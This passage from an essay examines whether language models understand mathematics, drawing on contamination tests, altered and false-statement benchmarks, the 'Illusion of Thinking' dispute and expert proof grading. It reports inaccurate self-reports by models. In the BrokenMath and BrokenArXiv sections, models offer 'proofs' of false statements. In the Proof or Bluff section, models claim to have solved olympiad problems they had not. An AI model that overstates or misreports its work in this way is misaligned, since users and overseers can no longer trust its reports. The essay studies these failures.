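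By 2026 there was much less doubt that AI could solve hard problems. Xiaohongshu, one of the two Chinese companies whose models scored full marks that July, said companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished, had to meet a time limit, and submitted their solutions to the organisers for grading. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* also reports that the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other leading models, all of which scored the full 42 points by his account. Riehl's objection still applies, since a time limit does not restrict how many attempts a system makes in parallel. But the unit distance conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis are far harder than any olympiad problem.

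Even a newly written problem may closely resemble one in the training data, so researchers also test models on altered problems. Many of the steps towards solving an open problem may already have been published.

### Whether a test for people works for a machine

In psychology, a construct is a trait that nobody can observe directly, such as extraversion or mathematical understanding. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several things to check, including whether the tasks cover all important aspects of the construct, whether scores predict later performance, and whether scores correlate with those on tests of similar abilities but not with those on tests of different abilities.

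Even for people, the olympiad is a limited test, because it leaves out choosing worthwhile questions and building theories, and it predicts research ability only loosely. Kevin Buzzard, now a professor at Imperial College London, recalled arriving in Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and being "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". This does not suggest that he failed to understand the problems he had solved. Success at the olympiad is better evidence of understanding olympiad mathematics than of broader mathematical ability.

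The step from people to machines needs more justification. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the general form of an inference from a test as

*M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*

where *M*(*F*) is the measured performance of a set of models *F*, *A* is a set of additional assumptions, and *I* is the conclusion. A score of 35 does not lead to "understands the mathematics" without some *A*. For contestants, *A* includes the assumption that anyone who can solve hard problems has mastered the basics.

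Vincent Vatter, a mathematics professor, found that this assumption fails for language models. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, he describes giving ChatGPT-5-Instant, a fast model from 2025, an exercise he sets for first-year students. The exercise is to prove that any *n* + 1 numbers chosen from 1 to 2*n* + 1 include two with no common factor above 1.

The model correctly noted that consecutive numbers never share such a factor, and sorted the numbers into the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, with 2*n* + 1 left over. This makes *n* + 1 groups for *n* + 1 chosen numbers, so there may be one number from each group and no complete pair. The model usually either forgot the leftover number or claimed that an odd number never shares a factor with an even one, which 9 and 6 disprove. In dozens of attempts it never finished the proof. Yet starting the pairs one place later is enough:

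{1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, …, {2*n*, 2*n* + 1}

Either two of the chosen numbers come from the same pair and are consecutive, or one comes from each group, so 1 is among them, and 1 shares no factor above 1 with any other number.

The same model worked out that half of all primes have the form *x*² + 3*y*². The proof draws on algebraic number theory that students need years to reach, and Vatter could not imagine a person who knew that theory making the mistake about odd and even numbers. A slower version of the model usually solved the exercise after discarding a flawed first attempt, so the example is weak evidence of what the best models can do now. But it shows why an examiner cannot skip the easy questions for a machine that has answered the hard ones. The 2025 Potemkin study made a similar point about models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

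Measurement invariance is the condition that a test works in the same way for two groups. Formally, solvers with the same level of the construct must have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to:

*P*(score | level, person) = *P*(score | level, machine)

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that psychologists check this condition carefully before moving a test from one human group to another. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) calls it an error to treat AI scores on human tests as strong evidence of human-like traits. Checking invariance for mathematical understanding would require an independent measure of a machine's understanding, and nobody has agreed on one.

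Combining many mathematics tests helps less than one might expect. Psychologists can use correlations between people's test scores to identify an underlying ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applied this method to a large public collection of model results and found that the dominant factor largely reflected model size. Larger models tend to do better at everything, so two tests can correlate without measuring the same ability. Kearns's alternative assumes that size influences abilities and that abilities influence scores, with some measurement error. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than an existing method based on size.

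*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes that researchers first state how a construct relates to other abilities and then test those relations. For Euclid's proof, a network of such relations might predict that a solver who can prove the theorem can also find the flaw in a false version and adapt the argument to primes of the form 4*k* + 3. Test results could then contradict a claim that a model understands the proof. The approach would not satisfy Searle, because it leaves open whether understanding really exists inside the model.

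Chen and colleagues would object to holding machines to stricter standards than people. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied to them on Daily Nous that an inference to the best explanation should use all the available information, including how the solver came to exist. He wrote that shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but not if they know that many people have been making convincing imitations.

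Probability theory supports him. A success multiplies the odds that a solver understands by

*P*(success | understands) / *P*(success | does not understand)

Suppose one in ten contestants who understand olympiad mathematics would win gold, but only one in 100,000 of those who do not. A gold medal then multiplies the odds that a contestant understands the mathematics by 10,000. Now suppose a machine with understanding would succeed half the time, and one without it could succeed a quarter of the time through memory and search. The same result then only doubles the odds that the machine understands. These figures are invented, and the real ones for machines are unknown. Maudlin's argument therefore weakens the evidence from solving problems and gives a reason to test the machine further, but it does not show that the machine lacks understanding.

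### Rival explanations and their predictions

Deciding whether understanding explains a model's success requires cases where understanding and rival explanations predict different results. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, by Melanie Mitchell, recalls the horse Clever Hans, who seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions, because the horse failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. An open problem meets the first of these conditions, since nobody knows the solution, but a mathematician who guides the model can still tell it which attempts look promising.

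The simplest alternative explanation for a model's success is recall. The solution may be in the training data, or the model may assemble one from similar problems. Mitchell, using Subbarao Kambhampati's term, calls the latter approximate retrieval. If the model relies on recall, it should do worse on new problems and on altered versions of old ones, and it may give the original answer to an altered question. Someone who understands the mathematics would still be able to solve a problem after changes that leave the method intact.

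A guesser can get a final answer from small cases or from the usual form of answers. In the olympiad problem about sunny lines, the possible numbers for *n* = 3 are 0, 1 and 3, and these are also the answer for every larger *n*. Anyone who works out the small case and assumes the pattern continues will pass a final-answer test without seeing why one line must run along a side. Guessing would therefore earn high marks for answers and much lower marks for proofs, and it cannot explain the five complete proofs of 2025.

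Large-scale search can produce proofs as well. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.02, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but 32 attempts give about a 48% chance of success. If a system relies on search, its success rate should fall sharply when it has fewer attempts, and solving one problem should not greatly reduce the computation needed for a related one, as with the brute-force prover. Search alone can settle an open problem, as it did in 1996 when an automated theorem prover proved the Robbins conjecture in algebra.

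When a search produces many attempts, someone or something still has to select the correct one. The proof checker Lean can do this for formal proofs without understanding anything. At the 2025 olympiad the models worked in ordinary language and had no such checker, so search explains how they produced candidate proofs better than it explains how they submitted five valid ones. Recognising a valid proof is part of what most people mean by understanding it.

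Shallow rules that happen to work are harder to exclude. A solver might have learned to substitute prime numbers whenever a problem mentions divisibility, which is roughly how problem 3 of the 2025 olympiad can be solved. It would then succeed on typical problems but make confident mistakes where the rule stops applying, as with primes of the form 5*k* + 4. It would also reach some correct answers for the wrong reasons. Mitchell's group found this in visual puzzles that required solvers to infer a rule from examples. When leading reasoning models produced the correct output, they stated a correct and intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the remaining cases, the models may not have used the rules they stated, because a solver can misreport its method.

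These explanations can be true together. A system might recall a lemma, search for a way to use it and discard failed attempts by a rule of thumb, as mathematicians also do. Even when a system solves an open problem, search and shallow rules may account for part of the work, and its scores cannot show how much.

### The charge of mere pattern matching

Critics often combine the rival explanations into the charge that language models do "mere pattern matching". One reply is that this charge is empty unless it predicts some failure. Mathematicians also match patterns, for example when they adapt a known proof to a similar theorem. If the model's pattern matching is inferior, critics should be able to name a task that the model will fail and a person with understanding would pass. Otherwise they can repeat the charge after every success. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change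 the Definition of Intelligence* reports Douglas Hofstadter's description of this habit, in which people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" as machines advance.

Some critics have made testable predictions. In 2025 Riehl expected models to be subtly wrong at the edge of research, citing a false assumption about higher-dimensional categories that every model she had asked had made. Davis and Marcus called it "pure fantasy" to forecast that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within a year. Ten months later an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. This counts heavily against their view of what the systems could do, but less against their doubts about understanding, since a system can solve a famous problem and still fail to explain or adapt its proof.

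But requiring a predicted failure is slightly too strict. Block's lookup table would never fail, and Maudlin uses it to argue that no output, however good, is enough to establish intelligence. Someone who agrees can still make the charge testable by predicting what researchers will find inside a model, such as separate memorised cases instead of a general method. Millière (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, likewise argues that these models' success challenges old assumptions about neural networks but that their internal mechanisms need further study.

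## Reasoning or recall: new problems and altered problems

Researchers test for recall with new problems and with altered versions of old ones. The best models of 2026 do so well on new contest problems that recall of the exact problem can no longer explain much of their success. Results on altered problems are more mixed. Changing the numbers and names in a problem affects models' performance less than it used to, but most models tested in 2026 would still try to prove a false statement when asked to.

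### Contamination and how to detect it

Contamination means that a model's training data contains a test problem, its solution or a closely related problem. In the worst case, the data contains the same problem word for word with a full solution. It may instead contain a translation or rewording, which a search for matching text will miss, or only a different problem that can be solved by the same method.

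Knowing the method is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. A student who adapts Euclid's proof to primes of the form 4*k* + 3, and later to primes of the form 3*k* + 2, is legitimately using a known method. But if a contest problem differs from a published one only in its numbers, a correct solution is poor evidence that the solver could have found the method alone.

Developers can also contaminate a test without training on it. If they build several versions of a model and release the one with the best score on a benchmark, that score will be a little too high.

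Outsiders rarely know what the training data contain, so they look for signs of memorisation in the model's output. *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2025) joined each problem to its answer, cut the text off at five points, and tested whether the model continued it exactly. It repeated the test with three reworded versions of each problem. A model that has never seen the problem should do about equally well on all versions, while one that has memorised it should do better on the original wording.

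For InternLM2-Math-7B, a small open model, the gap was 34.8% on English problems from PolyMath, a collection taken partly from famous contests, but only 0.9% on problems that Sun and colleagues gathered by hand from printed magazines and textbooks. For Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, the gaps were 38.8% and 17.6%. The size of the gap depends on the rewording, so the test can show that one collection is more contaminated than another but not that a collection is clean. It also detects only memorised wording, so a model that had studied a translation could pass it.

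### Contests held after training

A safer approach is to use problems that did not exist when the developers trained the model. *MathArena* does this with mathematics contests. Its team runs the models on the problems within a few days of a new contest and puts a warning on the leaderboard beside any model released after the contest. Each model attempts every problem four times, and its score is the average. The first MathArena paper covers more than 50 models and 162 problems from seven competitions.

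Contests are small, so the scores are uncertain. MathArena treats each answer as an independent trial, which gives a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

where *p* is the share of correct answers and *N* the number of answers. With 30 problems, four attempts at each and 90% correct, the standard error is 2.7 points and the 95% interval about ±5 points. This is somewhat optimistic as a guide to how the model would do on other problems, because four attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If only the 30 problems count as independent, the interval is about ±11 points.

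The team also looked for contamination in older contests by comparing the 2024 and 2025 editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). One edition may be harder than the other, so they used the contestants' results to adjust for difficulty. Suppose contestants needed 70% in 2025 and 65% in 2024 to reach the top 5%. A model that scores 70% on the 2025 paper should then score about 65% on the 2024 paper. If it scores 80%, the difference in difficulty doesn't explain the extra 15 points.

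Many models scored 10 to 20 points more on AIME 2024 than the contestants' results would predict, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points more. This comparison assumes that problems harder for people are harder for models to the same degree, which is doubtful. But the gap was much smaller for the less famous Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), as one would expect if the 2024 AIME problems had circulated more widely in training data.

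Even a new contest can include problems close to older ones. The MathArena team used an AI search tool and found that eight of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 and one of the 30 from HMMT had already appeared online in a similar form. Most were among the easier problems, and the team judged that the overlap did not affect the overall results.

Another way to avoid contamination is to choose an obscure contest. *Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (Golladay and Bani Yaghoub, 2025) tested three free-to-use models on 30 problems from the Missouri Collegiate Mathematics Competition. DeepSeek-V3 solved 83%, Gemini 2.0 Flash 60% and GPT-4o-mini 23%. But the Missouri contest takes some of its problems from famous sources, including the Putnam competition for American undergraduates and the Soviet olympiads. The study also did not compare these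 scores with scores on a famous contest of equal difficulty, so it cannot show whether obscurity lowered them.

Scores on new contests have since risen sharply. The best model released before the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad scored just under 5% on it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes a much larger version of MathArena, reports that GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 olympiad and GPT-5.5 scored 98%. GPT-5.5 also scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, after all three contests, so MathArena's warning would apply to its scores, although a few weeks leave little time to train on new problems.

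MathArena now also writes questions from the abstracts of new research papers. A language model drafts each question and checks that earlier work does not already answer it, and a team member reviews the result. The models being tested have no web search, since the answers are public. GPT-5.5 solved 74% of the questions from early 2026. On the 49 questions from June 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored about 91%, according to the tracking site LLM Reference. A model is very unlikely to have memorised a result published after its training, but it may have been trained on the earlier papers that the result builds on. Problems with no published solution protect better against recall.

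### Kinds of altered problem

Altered problems let testers check for recall without waiting for a new contest. A simple example is to find the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 24. The answer is 36, for a square with sides of 6. A tester can change this problem in several ways.

| Change | Altered problem | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | The perimeter is 40 | 100 |
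| New wording | A farmer has 24 metres of fence for a rectangular pen | 36 square metres |
| Irrelevant fact | The rectangle is drawn in blue ink, 5 units from the edge of the page | 36 |
| Changed assumption | One side must be at least twice as long as the other | 32 |
| False statement | Prove that the area is never more than 35 | The statement is false, because a square has area 36 |

New numbers, new wording and irrelevant facts don't change the method. The changed assumption rules out the square, which is the solution most people remember. If the shorter side is *a*, the area is *a*(12 − *a*), which grows until *a* = 6. But under the new condition *a* can be at most 4, so the best rectangle measures 4 by 8. A solver who answers 36 has probably recognised the problem without reading all of it.

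The best-known study of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in October 2024. They turned 100 school word problems from an older benchmark into templates and filled in each one 50 times with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions, though the strongest lost very little. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Adding irrelevant facts lowered them far more, by up to 65%. In a problem about a man picking kiwis, for example, some models subtracted five because the text mentioned that five of the kiwis were rather small.

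Later studies used harder problems. Putnam-AXIOM, by Aryan Gulati, Brando Miranda and colleagues, contains 522 problems from the Putnam competition and 100 variants with new constants and variable names. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, solved 41.9% of the originals and did 19.6 points worse on the variants. In MATH-Perturb, from early 2025, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark and wrote two new versions of each, one that the original method still solves and one that it does not. OpenAI's o1-mini lost about 16 points on the second kind. Any solver would be expected to lose some points there, because a problem that the standard method can't solve is usually harder.

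All these models are now several generations old. Their failures are good evidence that 2024 models relied partly on familiar numbers and methods, but we can infer little from them about a model that gets 98% on a new olympiad.

### How large a drop has to be

Suppose that a model attempts 100 problems in their published form and again in altered form. It solves 80 of the originals and 68 of the altered versions. The figures are invented, but drops of this size are common. The 12 points might be chance, because a model often fails on a second attempt at a problem that it solved on the first. To find out, one has to look at the pairs:

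| | Altered version solved | Altered version not solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Original not solved | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

The 62 pairs with two successes and the 14 with two failures do not help to decide whether the change mattered. That leaves 24 pairs, of which the model lost 18 and gained six. If the change made no difference, a loss would be as likely as a gain, and one would expect about 12 of each. McNemar's test measures how far the data are from such an even split:

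χ² = (18 − 6)² / (18 + 6) = 144 / 24 = 6

The probability of getting a value of 6 or more by chance is about 0.014. An exact calculation, which treats the 24 pairs as tosses of a fair coin, gives about 0.023. Ignoring the pairs and comparing 80 out of 100 with 68 out of 100 gives about 0.053, which many researchers would not count as significant. Using the same problems in both forms therefore makes the test more sensitive.

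The cause of a significant drop can still be unclear, because new numbers can make the arithmetic harder without changing the method. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, told GPT-5.2 to multiply whole numbers and reply with only the result. The model made no mistakes on pairs of numbers up to 126, but for 127 × 82 it gave 10314 instead of 10414. If an altered problem replaces 12 × 15 with 127 × 82, a model may fail because of one wrong digit. Testers can avoid this by choosing new numbers that are about as hard to calculate with as the old ones, or by allowing a calculator.

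Sato also looked for recall in multiplication itself. In the Qwen2.5 family of models, the correlation between accuracy and how often the numbers occurred in a large collection of web text fell from 0.27 in the smallest model to 0.04 in the largest. The errors changed too. Qwen2.5-32B answered 1006 for 34 × 29, exactly 20 more than the correct 986, which looks more like a slip in carrying than a failure of memory. Sato concludes that larger models rely more on rules. This is plausible, but the correlation would probably have fallen anyway, because the largest model got 98.6% of the products right, leaving few errors to explain.

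Altering only the problems a model has solved can also produce a drop in its score. Suppose a model solves each of 100 equally hard problems with a probability of 0.8, and a researcher then alters only the 80 it happened to solve. Its score on those originals is 100% by definition. But if the model tried the same 80 problems again, it would solve about 64 of them, or 80%. The researcher might mistake this 20-point drop for the effect of the alteration. McNemar's test does not correct for this, because the selection has removed every problem on which the model could have gained. The researcher can avoid the error by altering all the problems, or by running the originals a second time and comparing the altered versions with that score.

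### False statements

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, asked models to prove false statements. They started from more than 600 problems set in 2025 at school contests, including the IMO. A language model used the official solution to turn each problem into a false but plausible statement, and an IMO medallist then improved these statements or threw them out. For example, one olympiad problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a non-real root, and the altered version asks for a proof that all its roots are real. The final benchmark has 504 statements.

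A model fails if it offers a proof of the false statement. Petrov and colleagues call this sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistake. Another language model sorted the responses, and its labels matched human ones for 95% of a sample of 250. GPT-5 did best but still "proved" 29% of the false statements, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70%. Models that solved more of the original problems tended to "prove" fewer false statements (the correlation was −0.62), though DeepSeek-V3.1 had the third-best score on the originals.

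Difficulty explains part of the failure. Among problems that required a proof, GPT-5 accepted 48% of the false statements when it had failed to solve the original problem, and 22% when it had solved it. The 22% is more telling about understanding, because someone who can prove that a polynomial has a non-real root should notice that the opposite is false when asked to prove it.

However, the models may have been able to notice the error but not looked for it. When Petrov and colleagues told the models to check each statement before proving it, DeepSeek-V3.1's failure rate fell by 34 points. Contest problems are almost never false, and training on them rewards a model for finding a solution but never for objecting to the question. Students who have only seen true exercises may have the same habit of not questioning the problem.

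MathArena's newer test, BrokenArXiv, does something similar with 87 statements from research papers. A model passes if it either recognises that the statement is false or admits that it cannot prove it. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports these results from May 2026:

| Model | USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | False research statements handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 38% |
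| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 5% |

GPT-5.4 was almost as good as GPT-5.5 at the olympiad but failed on nearly two thirds of the false statements. The research statements are harder than olympiad problems, but that hardly excuses the failures, since a model passes if it admits it can't find a proof. The pass rate rose from 38% for GPT-5.4 to 72% for GPT-5.5, which suggests that developers can train away the habit of claiming to prove false statements fairly quickly, without a comparable gain in the ability to write proofs.

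### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Researchers can also change only the size of a problem. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They distrusted contest scores, partly because models did worse on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while people did better on the 2025 exam.

The puzzles were:

- Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of *n* disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one, with a third peg to help.
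- Checker Jumping, in which *n* red and *n* blue pieces in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing, in which *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World, in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order.

A simple way to solve the Tower of Hanoi with *n* disks is to move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the target peg, and then move the *n* − 1 disks on top of it. If *T*(*n*) is the number of moves, then *T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1, which gives *T*(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take seven moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1023. The method doesn't change with the number of disks, so a solver who understands it should in principle be able to handle any number.

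The Apple team tested models that write long reasoning traces, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, usually with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A simulator checked every move. On small puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did as well as or better than the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better on medium puzzles, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the reasoning traces became shorter, although the models were well below their output limit. Putting the full method in the prompt made almost no difference.

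The paper attracted much attention. Gary Marcus argued in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that it confirmed his old complaint that language models cannot reason reliably beyond the kind of examples in their training data. Others were unimpressed, including Willison, who wrote in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that it looked to him like a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose failings in language models.

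Lawsen (2025) published the most widely discussed reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, within days, and credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply makes three main objections.

One objection is that the output limit made the larger Tower of Hanoi puzzles impossible. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for the full solution with about 12 disks, and no model could have listed the moves for 15. Some models also stopped early and wrote that the pattern continued in the same way. The Apple team later dropped all cases above 12 disks. But the limit cannot explain the failures at eight disks, where the full list takes only about 2,600 tokens. The simulator found illegal moves in those answers, typically after about 40 of the 255, so the models had not merely stopped writing.

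Lawsen's second objection was correct. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and the Apple team had marked models as wrong for not finding one. The team left these cases out of the revised paper and pointed out that the models already failed with three pairs, a solvable case that takes 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four moves, although it could make around 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi. The Apple team suspects that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the contrast between the two puzzles is some of the paper's best evidence for recall.

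Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen admits that there were too few trials for firm conclusions. The program also appears in many textbooks, so the models may have memorized it. Shojaee and colleagues reply that writing it therefore reveals nothing about reasoning, and they compare it to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. The comparison is fair, but it also applies to their own puzzle, because the method for solving Tower of Hanoi is as well known as the program.

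A further explanation needs neither output limits nor a failure of reasoning. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *q*, independently of the others, it completes all of them with probability *q* raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks in 18.2% of attempts, which corresponds to *q* ≈ 0.993. The same value of *q* predicts the following:

| Disks | Moves | Predicted success |
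|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1023 | 0.1% |

A solver that gets 993 moves in 1000 right would therefore seem to collapse between seven and nine disks, although its method has not changed. The Apple team tried to rule out random slips by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable token, and it failed slightly sooner. This removes the randomness in choosing tokens, but the most probable token can still be wrong. But random slips would not make the traces shorter, and they do not explain failure after four moves of River Crossing.

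Later retests support parts of both positions. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that models still had trouble at about eight disks when they worked through the puzzle in stages, so output limits don't fully explain the failures. But the models could solve solvable versions of River Crossing with more than 100 pairs. The number of pairs is a poor measure of that puzzle's difficulty. With a boat for four, for example, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this keeps every actor with the right agent throughout.

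*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) shuffled the labels on the disks so that a memorised list of moves would be useless. Accuracy fell with length just as before, and the curve fitted a model in which small random errors build up. This is evidence against both simple recall of the move list and a sudden failure of reasoning. *LEAD* (2026) gave models the best strategy and compared long runs with runs in which the model saw only the current position and had to produce one move and the resulting position. Unlike the original experiment, this setup can separate choosing the wrong move from recording its result wrongly.

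Newer models still have this problem. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the experiment to nine puzzles and to models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, and again reported limits that depend on puzzle size. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), leading models without tools failed on long chains of steps in logic circuits, but they did far better when they could write and run code.

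The most recent results come from different tasks, in which a model has to find something out by experiment, such as which coin is counterfeit. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol solved 71 of the 84 hardest cases, while two weaker models solved 32 and 7 and a reference solver solved 79. The comparison is uneven because GPT-6.1 Sol ran in OpenAI's coding software, while one of the weaker models hit its output limit in more than a quarter of its decisions. Seventeen months after Lawsen's reply, researchers still had trouble separating a model's reasoning from the effect of the limit on its output.

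These puzzles may also have little to do with mathematics. The programmer Sean Goedecke, quoted in Dubach's *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, objected that they mostly require a solver to follow an algorithm the way a computer does. A mathematician who has proved that Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves understands the puzzle very well, but might still make a mistake writing out all 1023 moves for ten disks.

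### Robustness in models and in people

A model that does as well on new and altered problems as on the originals is not relying on memorised solutions. It has some method that works beyond the examples it has seen. That method could still be search or a shallow rule, since a rule can keep giving correct answers through every change a tester happened to make. A solver who has learned that the best rectangle is always a square will pass any test that changes only the numbers and wording, and will fail only when someone changes an assumption the rule depends on.

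People also fail on altered problems, so a drop in score doesn't prove that a model lacks understanding. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them worked out an age from the two numbers. The children could add, but school had taught them that every problem has an answer and that the numbers in the text lead to it. A language model does something very similar when it subtracts the small kiwis or proves a false theorem.

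Adults do the same when a familiar method stops working. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people had to measure out an amount of water with three jars. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units, they could get 100 by filling the largest jar and removing 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems solved this way, Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 and asked for 20. Most used the long method again, although 23 − 3 is enough. He then gave them jars of 28, 76 and 3 and asked for 25. The long method gives 42, and many people who had practised it could not find the answer, 28 − 3, in the time allowed. People who had not practised the long method rarely had trouble.

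## Correct answers without correct proofs

Altering a problem tests whether a solver's method still works. A more direct test is to read the whole solution and check whether it proves the answer. In early 2025, leading models often reached correct answers to olympiad problems through arguments that did not prove them. A year later, the best models wrote valid proofs for almost every problem of the same kind. These results depend on how accurately people and models grade proofs, and both make mistakes.

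### How a wrong argument can reach a right answer

Guessing from small cases gives the right formula for the sum of the first *n* odd numbers, but it fails for the number of regions formed by joining points on a circle. If every pair of points is joined by a straight line and no three lines meet at one point inside the circle, one to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Six points give 31 regions, although the doubling pattern suggests 32.

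To prove this, draw the lines one at a time. Each new line adds one region, plus one more for every earlier line that it crosses inside the circle. The total is therefore one, plus the number of lines, plus the number of crossings. Every pair of points gives a line, and every set of four points gives exactly one crossing. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*,

regions = 1 + C(*n*, 2) + C(*n*, 4)

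For six points the formula gives 1 + 15 + 15 = 31. It also explains the false pattern, because it equals the number of ways to choose at most four things from *n* − 1. With four things or fewer, this includes every possible choice, so the total is 2ⁿ⁻¹. With five things, it excludes only the choice of all five, so the total is 32 − 1. A test that checked only the final answer for five points would give full marks to someone who guessed 2ⁿ⁻¹.

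A solver can also prove only half of what the problem asks. Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *Brains vs. Bytes*, give the example of finding all functions *f* on the real numbers for which

*f*(*x*² − *y*²) = *x* *f*(*x*) − *y* *f*(*y*)

In their example, a model tries *f*(*x*) = *kx*, sees that it works, and gives it as the answer. The answer is correct, but the model has not shown that no other function works. To show this, set *y* = 0, which gives *f*(*x*²) = *x* *f*(*x*). The equation then becomes *f*(*x*² − *y*²) = *f*(*x*²) − *f*(*y*²), and a little more work shows that *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) for all *a* and *b*. Now calculate *f*((*x* + 1)²) in two ways:

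(*x* + 1)(*f*(*x*) + *f*(1)) = *x* *f*(*x*) + 2*f*(*x*) + *f*(1)

This simplifies to *f*(*x*) = *x* *f*(1), so *f* must be a constant times *x*. A test that grades only the final answer gives the same mark whether or not the solution includes these lines.

### Two studies from early 2025

Mahdavi and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave five models 455 problems from the 2009 to 2023 IMO shortlists, from which each year's six contest problems are chosen. Seven evaluators read the solutions. Each was a former national-level olympiad medallist, or had a relevant doctorate or was working towards one.

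| Model | Fully correct solutions | Correct final answers, where the problem had one | Fully correct solutions among those with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.8% | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 3.3% | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| o1 | 1.9% | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0% | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 0% | 35.0% | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the most correct answers, but none of them came with a valid solution. The percentages in the last column are probably based on very few solutions, since 12.5% is one in eight and 14.3% is one in seven, but the overall result is still clear. The models failed even though the problems had been public for years and some of the solutions may well have been in their training data.

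Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested models on new problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), all six of which require proofs. They began within hours of the problems' release and eventually had 11 models attempt each problem four times. Two experts independently marked each solution out of seven points. All the experts had been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one.

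The best model, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 out of 42 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0, mostly from the two easiest problems. The other seven models averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions earned full marks. Yet leading models performed about as well as top human contestants in competitions that require only numerical answers.

Human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed to have solved it. Petrov and colleagues mention only two exceptions, both from o3, which said it could not give a rigorous proof.

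The study counts Gemini 2.5 Pro, which earned about 25% of the points, as a model released before the problems became public. *Beyond Benchmarks*, from the same research group, evidently does not. It reports just under 5% for the best earlier model, which matches the 2.0 points earned by the original DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3.

### How quickly the proofs improved

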